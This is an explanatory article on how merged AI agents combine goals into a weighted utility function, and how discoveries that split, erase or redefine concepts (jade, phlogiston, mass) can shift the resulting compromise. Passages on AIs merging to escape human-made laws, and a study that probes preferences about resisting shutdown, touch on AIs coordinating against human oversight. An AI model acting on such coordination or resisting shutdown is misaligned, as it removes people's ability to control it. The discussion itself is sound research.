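# How changes in an AI's world model can alter a compromise built into its goals

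## What a merged agent is, and how its goals can lose their meaning

A merged agent is a single agent that replaces two or more earlier ones and acts on a combination of their goals. The idea comes from speculation about advanced artificial intelligence, where writers have proposed merging since at least 2008 as an alternative to war or trade between powerful systems with different goals. The earlier agents are the parties to the merger, and their agreement is the bargain. The parties have to state their goals in terms of things such as paperclips or gold, and the merged agent may later learn that one of those things is really two things, or does not exist. It then has to work out what the bargain requires, although the parties who made it no longer exist.

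### Utility functions and the case for merging

Most of this literature describes an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent has such a function only if its preferences are coherent, which requires them to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. For example, a 30% chance of a utility of 10, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 3, so the agent chooses it over a guaranteed utility of 2.

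*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious April Fools' Day essay on theology from Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, explains why two such agents with incompatible goals might merge instead of fighting. Alexander imagines a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien one that wants thumbtacks. War would expose each to total defeat and divert resources into weapons. It might leave the winner too weak to face a third power, and the loser might wreck everything out of spite or strategy. If both can predict who would win, they also have no need to fight. So if they agree that the odds are 60 to 40, they might both rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, which Alexander calls a "values handshake". Compared with a treaty that halves the universe, merging lets them put each resource to the use it suits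 best and present outsiders with a united front.

In an earlier short story, Slate Star Codex's *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), the two sides adopt the "vector average" of their values. This is supposed to benefit both because most value systems are not diametrically opposed. A commenter, aphyer, objected that the gain depends on diminishing returns. An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. The objection is right about those two options, but fighting also destroys resources. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, a 60% chance of victory is worth 54% of the universe to such an agent, so a guaranteed 60% share is better.

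The computer engineer Wei Dai made the economic case for merging earlier, in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list that compared two AIs with two corporations. Corporations that trade pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. A corporate merger removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own ends. Two AIs could avoid agency costs as well by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, giving it all their information and assets, and checking once, during construction, that it really pursues the agreed function. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one this way. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai added that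 AIs able to merge would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws for protection.

The weighted average is the merged agent's compromise utility function, and the numbers that multiply the parties' utility functions are the weights. For two parties, A and B:

U_M(x) = w_A · U_A(x) + w_B · U_B(x)

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, apart from an added constant that changes no choice. The parties and the merged agent must all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. The merged agent must also satisfy Pareto optimality, meaning that it is indifferent between two options whenever every party is, and prefers any option that is better for one party and no worse for the others. Because it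 is indifferent whenever all the parties are, its utility can depend only on theirs. A coin toss between two options gives each party the average of its two utilities, and it must do the same for the merged agent. That holds for every pair of options only if the dependence is linear. The weights are therefore constants that later discoveries do not change. The parties must choose the weights themselves, and the theorem does not hold when their beliefs differ.

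The weights in a merged agent's goals do not by themselves determine how it divides resources. Suppose that 100 tonnes of metal can become paperclips or thumbtacks, and that each party's utility rises in proportion to the tonnage of its product. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each tonne of paperclips adds 0.6 and each tonne of thumbtacks adds 0.4, so the merged agent makes only paperclips. Alexander's 60-40 mix follows from the same weights if returns diminish suitably, for example if each party's utility is the logarithm of its tonnage. With p tonnes of paperclips and t tonnes of thumbtacks, where p + t = 100, the sum 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln t is largest when p = 60 and t = 40. Neither Alexander nor Dai makes this calculation, but it shows that the word "bargain" is ambiguous. The parties may have agreed on weights, shares of resources or expected gains, and a change that preserves one of these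 can alter the others.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives a harsher case. One AI gains 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, and a merged agent that maximises the plain sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, however slim the margin. If paperclips would succeed with a probability of 0.95 and staples with 0.90, the merged agent would pursue only paperclips. The staple AI knows this in advance, so it refuses to merge. It would accept a chance close to 50%, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never value a gamble between two goals more than the better of the two. The AIs can solve this by tossing a coin they both trust before they build the new agent. The winner's goal becomes the new agent's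 goal, which gives paperclips a 47.5% chance of success and staples 45%.

In the same example, Dai notes in brackets, but does not pursue, that the two goals conflict only if the AIs' definitions of "accessible universe" overlap sufficiently. Suppose each definition covers 100 regions of equal size, and each party needs 60. If the definitions cover the same 100 regions, the two targets require 120, and one party must fail. If only 80 regions fall under both definitions, the definitions together cover 120, and each party can have its 60. Whether the goals conflict therefore depends on what "accessible universe" refers to, and a new cosmology could change the answer after the merger.

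### Whether AIs will have utility functions to merge

All of this assumes that the agents have utility functions that can be added together. Critics doubt that AIs will have them in any usable form. A neural network may act purposefully even though whatever drives its choices is spread across its parameters and too entangled with everything else to isolate. Defenders of merging reply that an AI might only need to find the part of its network that scores outcomes, and could then optimise for the average of two such parts without writing either down. They also expect self-improving AIs to move towards explicit values, which protect against drift and make deals easier. Even AIs without utility functions could negotiate over a successor they build together.

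Language models provide some evidence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options reversed, and fitted a statistical model that assigns every outcome an average utility and a spread. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

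The trend has partly held up. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. On everyday questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). On workplace tasks, the correlation was no longer statistically significant once the study excluded models that strongly favour whichever option appears in a particular position.

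Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, with steadily more of whatever made it worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick the better versions at least as often as the worse ones, so even one small dip in the rate of choice counted as a failure. Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of cases passed on average. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, although models that reasoned before answering often did better.

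Averaging can also produce a consistent ranking that is absent from the underlying choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, collected 60 sets of moral choices from five models. A single ranking fitted 36 of the sets, but only 8 decisively. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, but it matched none of the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also pool answers from the two orders in which they present each pair, so the criticism applies to their result, though it does not by itself explain away a fit of 92%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports inconsistencies in seven open-weight models that no single ordering with random noise could produce. A mixture of several consistent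 orderings often predicted the choices better. Such a model is more like a group that has not yet merged than an agent with one utility function.

Even a well-fitted utility function may not be a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. But when the researchers promised a model an outcome it ranked highly in return for good writing, judges preferred the result to writing done for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When they simply urged the model to try hard, its writing won 76.8% of comparisons.

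The weighted sum is therefore an idealisation for current language models. But the problem of changing concepts can also affect a compromise that takes the form of a written charter or a trained network, because its goals still have to refer to something.

Merging in this sense is different from averaging the parameters of two neural networks. Engineers also call those parameters weights, but a weight in a compromise utility function multiplies a party's goals. Averaging parameters can change behaviour even when the two networks behave identically. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by each of two parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. A weighted sum of two identical utility functions, by contrast, ranks outcomes exactly as the originals did.

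### How a term can split, vanish or change its definition

An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to an agent's model of the world. An ontological shift occurs when the agent replaces one ontology with another. This can affect the agent's goals because their terms are concepts that refer to things a party cares about, and the new ontology may not contain those concepts. A utility function, for example, assigns numbers to descriptions of outcomes. If the new model describes outcomes using concepts the function doesn't contain, the function can't assign them numbers until something connects the old terms to the new descriptions.

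Suppose that party A values jade and party B values gold. They merge with equal weights and equally fast diminishing returns, so the merged agent divides its mining effort evenly between the two. People had treated jade as one kind of stone for centuries until 1863, when the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two minerals: nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. A merged agent that makes this discovery finds no entry for either mineral in A's utility function. It might count only nephrite as jade, only jadeite, both equally, or both at different rates. Each of these options is a reading of the term. A translation rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that picks the reading of every term after a shift. The meaning of gold has not changed, but B still has a stake in the choice, because mining A's stones takes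 effort away from mining gold.

Jade is an example of a split, where one old term corresponds to two or more things in the new ontology. A term vanishes when nothing in the new ontology corresponds to it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies released. Antoine Lavoisier's account of combustion as a reaction with oxygen included no such substance, so a party that had wanted as much phlogiston as possible would have had a goal that referred to nothing.

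A shift redefines a term when a new concept takes over the name and agrees with the old one in familiar cases but differs elsewhere. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, a helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons would have separately. A party that values mass would have no objection to fusing hydrogen into helium under Newton's theory, but under Einstein's, if "mass" now means the mass of each body, fusion destroys some of what the party wants. The line between redefining a term and splitting it is not always sharp, since total energy in relativity could also replace the old concept of mass.

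Writers have mostly discussed merging and ontological shifts separately. In their pieces on merging, Alexander and Dai treat the meaning of the parties' goals as settled and ask how to combine them. They come closest to discussing ontological shifts in the remark about the accessible universe. Work on ontological shifts, including Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on "ontological crises" and Dai's 2012 essay on such crises in humans, has mainly concerned one agent with one set of goals. If such an agent translates its goals poorly into a new world model, it loses some of what it valued. In a merged agent, as the jade case implies, a poor translation can also move resources from one party to another, even though the weights stay as the parties set them.

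There are four views on what the merged agent should do when its concepts change. The first is that the compromise can be carried over by mapping old concepts to new ones. The second is that there will be less trouble to begin with, because well-chosen concepts survive changes of theory. The third is that the agent should judge each party's goals by that party's own model of the world. The fourth, held by sceptics of the other three, is that the old wording doesn't settle what the agent should do, so the parties should strike bargains that depend on it less.

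## The view that a mapping between old and new concepts can carry the compromise over

A merged agent could deal with an ontological shift by translating its goals. If it can work out which old situation each new situation corresponds to, it can use the value the parties gave the old one. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed an algorithm that finds such a correspondence. Economists have instead proved what should stay fixed in an agent's beliefs and preferences when it discovers possibilities it had never conceived of. Most of what either approach implies for a merger has to be deduced.

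### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms, it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do. De Blanc looks for a procedure that translates a utility function from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. He rejects defining goals over the agent's sensory inputs because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world.

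The procedure works on finite state models, each with a limited number of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on that action and the previous state, and the resulting state produces a signal that the agent senses. Both the move and the signal can be random. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A holds the probability of each signal in each state. The two models can have different states, but to be comparable they must share the same actions and signals, which belong to the agent's body and not to its theories.

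The agent then needs a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map runs in that direction because the agent only knows what the old states are worth. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's value is the average under that distribution:

(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U(i)

Here j is a new state, i runs over the old states, and φ(i, j) is the probability with which φ maps j to i. If φ maps a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 70% and to an old state worth 0 with probability 30%, the new state is worth 7. Since this is an average, no new state can be worth more than the best old state or less than the worst.

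De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and it should come close to this if they are nearly isomorphic. The nearly isomorphic case is the one that matters in practice, because an agent has no reason to switch between isomorphic models, while two good models of the same world should resemble each other.

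To measure how closely the models match, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, in which each model can simulate the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model with φ, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should match the new model's prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model, and translated states should produce the right signals.

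De Blanc scores the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total:

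Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

In each product, the rightmost matrix acts first. The last two terms follow de Blanc's prose because his printed equation gives them an extra map that does not fit the sizes of the matrices.

In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which depends on which distribution is treated as the true one. For example, the divergence is 0.51 if a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a 90% chance, but 0.37 if the two swap roles. The commenter wondered whether this would make an agent behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The full criterion adds up errors in both directions, so it gives the same total if the old and new models trade places. However, it doesn't guarantee that two translations in a row will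 give the same result as one direct translation, so a merged agent's goals could depend on the order in which it made its discoveries.

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but it stays where it is if it moves towards an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, stop one step short of it because the corridor is longer than it thought.

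His program started from random maps and made small improvements until none helped. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change can improve even though a better one may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
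| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent goes to the right end as expected. The only new cell without a clear counterpart is the middle one, which φ divides almost equally between old cells 2 and 3. (Its column adds up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

The criterion explains this division. Suppose φ mapped the middle cell entirely to old cell 2, while φ⁻¹ stayed as de Blanc published it. In the old model, a step left from cell 2 leads to the left end of the corridor. In the new model, a step left from the middle leads to new cell 2. The translation would therefore give zero probability to an outcome that is certain, which makes the divergence infinite. If φ mapped the middle cell entirely to old cell 3, a step right would cause the same problem. With the published division,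 the translation gives the correct result a probability of 0.35 for a step left and 0.36 for a step right, so the divergence is finite, although the predictions are poor.

De Blanc observes that an agent can translate from one corridor to the other and back and nearly recover what it started with. The mapping is least reliable for the middle cell, the only part that is really new. On a round trip from the new model to the old and back, the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always ends up as one of its neighbours.

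### Two parties in the corridor

De Blanc's agent wants something that exists in both corridors. Suppose instead that the agent is a merger of party A, which wants it to stand in old cell 2, and party B, which wants it to stand in old cell 3. De Blanc does not consider this case, but his matrix yields utilities over the new cells of (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) for B.

The middle cell half-satisfies both parties, and neither bargained over such an option. Before the shift, every cell gave one party everything or gave both nothing, so they could share only by chance. A fair coin toss between old cells 2 and 3 was worth 0.5 to each. The middle cell now offers almost the same with certainty, so parties that maximise expected utility should be nearly indifferent between the two. But 0.503 began as a probability that φ assigned, and the formula turned it into a degree of satisfaction.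 No hidden fact determines whether the middle cell is old cell 2. A party that wanted the agent in exactly that place might consider the middle cell worthless, and its old utility function doesn't specify the middle cell's value.

The parties' results depend heavily on this one column of the matrix. Suppose A's weight is 0.6, B's is 0.4, and the merged agent has to choose between the middle cell and new cell 4. New cell 4 is worth 1 to B and nothing to A, so the merged agent values it at 0.4.

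| How φ reads the middle cell | Its value to A | Its value to B | Its value to the merged agent | Choice | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, as published | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0.500 | Middle cell | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Entirely as old cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Middle cell | 1 | 0 |
| Entirely as old cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Either | 0 | 1 |

A map that gives the middle cell entirely to one party gives that party everything. This makes local optima a bigger problem for a merger than for a single agent. If two runs of the program produce different maps, one may favor A and the other B. Besides the criterion, the parties would have to agree on how to search for a map and how to choose among the results.

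A party can also lose all its influence if the mapping has no counterpart for what it values. If every entry in an old state's row of φ is zero, no new state counts as that old state even in part. A party that valued only that state would get a utility of zero whatever the merged agent did, so its weight would not affect the agent's choices. Even if that party had a weight of 0.6 and the other had 0.4, the merged agent would act as if the other party had set its goals alone.

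De Blanc's criterion makes this outcome unlikely. If the old model allows the agent to enter a state, a row of zeros makes the translated new model rule out a move that the old one permits. The divergence is then infinite, so the program will prefer any map with a finite score. Such a map may still give a party something it would not have wanted. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that a candle in a closed jar went out because the air could absorb no more of it. In the new model, the candle goes out because the air has too little oxygen. A map based on how states behave would probably pair this air with air full of phlogiston. A party that valued phlogiston would then keep its claim, but would get jars in which candles go out.

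### Why a shared map leaves the weights alone

The merged agent can translate its compromise utility function as a whole, or it can translate each party's function and then combine them. If it uses the same φ throughout, the results are identical. For any new state j:

Σᵢ φ(i, j) · [w_A · U_A(i) + w_B · U_B(i)] = w_A · Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U_A(i) + w_B · Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U_B(i)

In de Blanc's notation:

(w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B)∘φ = w_A · (U_A∘φ) + w_B · (U_B∘φ)

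The result holds because φ takes averages, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It holds for any number of parties, any φ, and any series of shifts. The merged agent could discard the parties' separate utility functions and keep only their weighted sum. φ preserves the weights, but not necessarily the rest of the bargain. All three maps in the table use the same weights, yet B's result ranges from 0 to 1 across them.

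The equation fails if each party has its own map. Suppose the weights are equal, A's map matches the middle cell to old cell 2, and B's map matches it to old cell 3. Each party thinks the middle cell is what it wanted, so the cell's combined value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. No shared map could produce this value, because the merged agent valued the old cells at (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and an average of those values cannot exceed 0.5. If A and B had wanted each other's cells but kept their own maps, the old total would still be (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), but the middle cell would be worth 0. The total alone therefore cannot determine the translated values, and the merged agent has to keep the parties' goals separate.

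De Blanc suggests that a programmer could write a utility function for one ontology and have it automatically translated into all the others before switching the agent on. Parties to a merger could use the same approach to inspect every translation before they commit. But they could do this only for ontologies they can list or describe in advance, and only for small models, since De Blanc describes his method as computationally intractable for large ontologies. He also calls it ad hoc and limited to one class of ontologies. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models divide time differently, or if their states are continuous. A forum commenter thought the search for an algorithm was premature at best, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises many unsolved philosophical problems. De Blanc hoped to open the subject for others, and his one small example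 is too little evidence that structural matching would work on a realistic model of the world.

### What decision theorists keep fixed

Economists who study unawareness, which is the lack of a concept rather than of information, usually take the correspondence between old and new states as given. For example, Burkhard Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011) uses projections that turn a detailed description of the world into a cruder one by erasing facts. Like φ, they run from the richer model to the poorer one, but each detailed state has exactly one crude counterpart. Every crude state also corresponds to at least one detailed state, so no row can be all zeros, and projecting in two steps always gives the same result as projecting directly. This approach can therefore represent an old model that is too coarse, but not one that is wrong. In the corridor, a projection would have to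 assign the middle cell to one party or the other.

Once the correspondence is in place, an agent still has to settle what to keep when its view of the world expands. Ordinary Bayesian updating covers only new information that rules possibilities out. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) covers the discovery of new outcomes, new actions and new links between them. Their example is Columbus, who could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding an unknown continent.

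Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of which outcome each action would produce. With two actions and two outcomes there are four states. A third outcome raises the number to nine, and the original four remain among them. A third action raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits according to what the new action would do. Under their axioms, the agent keeps the relative likelihood of any two old states, E and F:

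π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose a prospector thinks a seam has a 60% chance of holding gold and a 40% chance of holding jade. If the prospector then gives a 20% chance to a mineral nobody had thought of, the old chances fall to 48% and 32%, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. The agent also ranks gambles over the old outcomes as before, so its new utility function extends the old one. For a merged agent, this would preserve every trade-off that the parties had already settled.

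The theory does not determine the 20% in this example or what the new mineral is worth. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory also doesn't explain where an agent's initial probabilities come from. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) partly fills the first gap with rules for predicting when something new will turn up. The oldest, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, gives a chance of 1/(T + 1) after T samples, so a merged agent that had examined ten stones would assign a probability of 1/11 to the next being of a new kind. This rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, though others do not. It could help parties judge how much their bargain depends on unknown concepts, but not how to value what they find.

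Keeping ratios fixed is also too strict when a discovery carries information about the old possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates growth in an agent's awareness from any ordinary updating that comes with it, and finds that reverse Bayesianism holds overall only when the updating changes nothing. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a new outcome to eliminate states that the agent used to consider possible, which is closer to what happens when a term vanishes.

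### When an outcome splits

Karni and Vierø's framework can add outcomes, but it cannot split an existing one, which is what happens to jade. The philosopher and economist Franz Dietrich covers this case in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018). The theorem in the title, by the statistician Leonard Savage, gives conditions under which an agent's choices reveal both probabilities and utilities. Dietrich extends it to agents whose concepts change, and proves that six conditions are equivalent to maximising expected utility while following three rules:

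- Outcomes that the change leaves intact keep their utilities, except that the agent may multiply them all by one positive number and add a constant.
- Events that the change leaves intact keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, keep exactly the same probabilities however the agent describes the world.

For a single agent, the rescaling in the first rule is harmless, because multiplying all its utilities by 2 changes none of its choices. It is also harmless in a merger if the merged agent rescales its compromise utility function as a whole, because the ratio between the parties stays the same. But applying the rule to each party's function separately can change the compromise. If the parties have equal weights, doubling A's function and leaving B's alone has the same effect as changing the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, even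 though it follows Dietrich's rule and leaves the official weights unchanged.

The parties cannot always prevent this by forbidding rescaling. Dietrich shows that an agent that moves through several sets of concepts may be unable to keep one consistent scale. Suppose the first and second sets share outcomes a and b, the second and third share c and d, and the third and first share e and f. Even if the agent makes its scales agree on the first two pairs, the gap between e and f can be 1 under the first set and 2 under the third.

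Dietrich's rules place almost no limits on the utilities of the new pieces. If an agent ranked only jade, gold and nothing, and jade splits into nephrite and jadeite, the outcomes that survive intact are gold and nothing. The first rule then requires only that the agent still prefer gold to nothing, if it did before. Dietrich also describes a more demanding "classical" case, in which the utility of a coarse outcome is the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that A valued a tonne of jade at 1, and that 80% of jade is nephrite. Then:

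0.8 · U(nephrite) + 0.2 · U(jadeite) = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. Both minerals could be worth 1, nephrite could be worth 1.25 and jadeite nothing, or nephrite could be worth nothing and jadeite 5. Suppose B values a tonne of gold at 1, the weights are equal, and returns do not diminish. The merged agent would then be indifferent between jadeite and gold in the first case, ignore jadeite in the second, and give up as much as five tonnes of gold for one tonne of jadeite in the third. Dietrich doubts that the classical case is realistic, because it requires the agent to value "jade" as if it already knew about distinctions it had never made.

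De Blanc's formula makes the value of a new state an average of old values, so a map that treats both minerals as jade gives each a value of 1. The answer is definite, but no discovery can be better than the best outcome the parties had imagined. In Dietrich's classical case, the old value is instead an average of new ones, so a discovery can be better than that outcome, but someone has to decide how much better.

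### Extensions to groups

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study what happens when people with conflicting interests refine their options before they choose. An arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realise they can divide it so that the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind, which are the parts they value most. London and Mohseni assume that an option's present value equals its expected value after refinement. Refinement still has a positive expected value, because people can then choose the better versions. They prove that when two parties bargain, refinement is also expected to leave both better off.

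Suppose the arborist and the baker merge, and the merged agent later learns to distinguish the orange's seeds from its rind. A shared φ would map both "arborist gets seeds, baker gets rind" and "arborist gets rind, baker gets seeds" to the same old outcome, "divide the orange". The merged agent would then value the two equally, although the first is the best division and the second is the worst. To find the better one, the agent needs to know how each party would have valued seeds and rind separately, and the old combined function does not contain that information.

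The weights can also depend on which options exist. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two rules for adding up people's utilities fairly. Both set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, but one considers only the options now available and the other considers all possible alternatives. If parties chose their weights on this basis, a discovery could change the scale. In the case where nephrite is worth 1.25 and jadeite nothing, A's new best option is pure nephrite. Resetting that to 1 lowers the value of ordinary mixed jade from 1 to 0.8, so A's stake in every old choice falls by a fifth while B's stays the same. Without the reset, A would gain influence over any choice that involves nephrite. The parties would need to specify in advance whether to rescale.

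Another approach is to ask the parties again. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), participants report what they want to a mediator, who tells everyone about any considerations that some of them had missed. They revise their reports and repeat the process until nobody has anything to add. The mediator then chooses the outcome with the highest total value, given what the group now knows. Payments make honest reporting the best strategy, and can reward a participant who alone brings up something important. The procedure requires that preferences can be measured in money and that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Participants who suspect that they have blind spots may also refuse to join, because they might have to help pay for other people's discoveries. A merged agent has a more basic problem, because the parties no longer exist. It could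 use such a procedure only if it had kept copies of them that could still answer questions, or if they had pooled their concepts before merging. Pooling would not help with anything discovered after the merger.

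## The view that well-chosen concepts survive changes of theory

A merged agent has to translate its goals only when a new theory drops or alters the concepts in them. Some writers expect this to happen less often than one would expect from the examples of jade and phlogiston, because the things people value are described at a level that new theories seldom change. There is also a mathematical argument, based on Wentworth and Lorell's (2025) proof in *Natural Latents* that concepts of a certain kind must reappear, in some form, in any other model that meets a few conditions. If the parties stated their goals in such concepts, they would have much less to settle in advance.

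### Values above the level where theories change

Physicists have replaced their account of matter several times, but people still want the same things from a chair. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent inside the world it reasons about, offers an explanation. Everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and not in models of atoms and quarks. People can therefore keep their values when their picture of the lowest level changes radically. If de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent had wanted the room to feel warm to the people in it, the switch to quantum physics would not have changed its goal.

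A footnote in the survey leaves open what happens to values if the high-level model changes too. Demski and Garrabrant also note that models at different levels do not match perfectly. A contradiction between them may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one of them needs revision. With jade, a carver who wants a tough green stone can ignore the chemistry, but a collector who wants real jade cannot, because what counts as real may depend on what the stone is made of.

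In the LessWrong discussion *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, Thane Ruthenis went further and argued that real values survive every shift. When people learned that they consist of atoms, they did not stop valuing one another. They attached the same value to the new description, which some writers call rebinding. Ruthenis applied this to a believer faced with the conclusion that God does not exist. The believer may have valued faith for its own sake, and will refuse to change their mind. They may have valued something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly. Or they may have wanted an accurate picture of the world and sincerely thought that God was part of it. In Ruthenis's view, their values stay the same in all these cases. Similarly, a child whose mother had no time to bake a promised cake still wants cake, and he can bake one himself.

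Other participants objected that God is not like a cake, because believers think that God makes other things good. Ruthenis replied that such values had only ever been instrumental. One critic imagined a robot that values only experiences and learns that no being in its universe can have any. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot and saw no problem in that. That may be right for a lone agent, but in a merger, which nobody in the discussion considers, the robot would lose all its influence, like a party whose row in de Blanc's map contains only zeros.

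The same critic argued that a believer who loses their faith becomes a different agent in the same body, one the believer would not accept as an heir. Ruthenis answered that religions encourage people to think this way, and that a person's deepest values still guide how they rebuild the rest. The objection has more force for a merger, because a merged agent really is an heir and may inherit a utility function that contains the term "jade" without the reasons behind it. It cannot ask whether A wanted a mineral, a colour or a tradition. Parties that intend to rely on rebinding should therefore record the reasons for their goals.

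Ruthenis also suggested that a value might be defined by its robustness to changes of theory. That would make the claim true by definition. A party that had wanted phlogiston would never have valued it under this definition, which doesn't help identify what the party valued instead.

### Natural latents

Rebinding works only if the new ontology contains something suitable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be certain of this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models contain observables, which the agents can measure, and latents, which are variables they cannot observe directly but use to explain the observables. Alice and Bob may use entirely different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

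The theorem concerns a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, and uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

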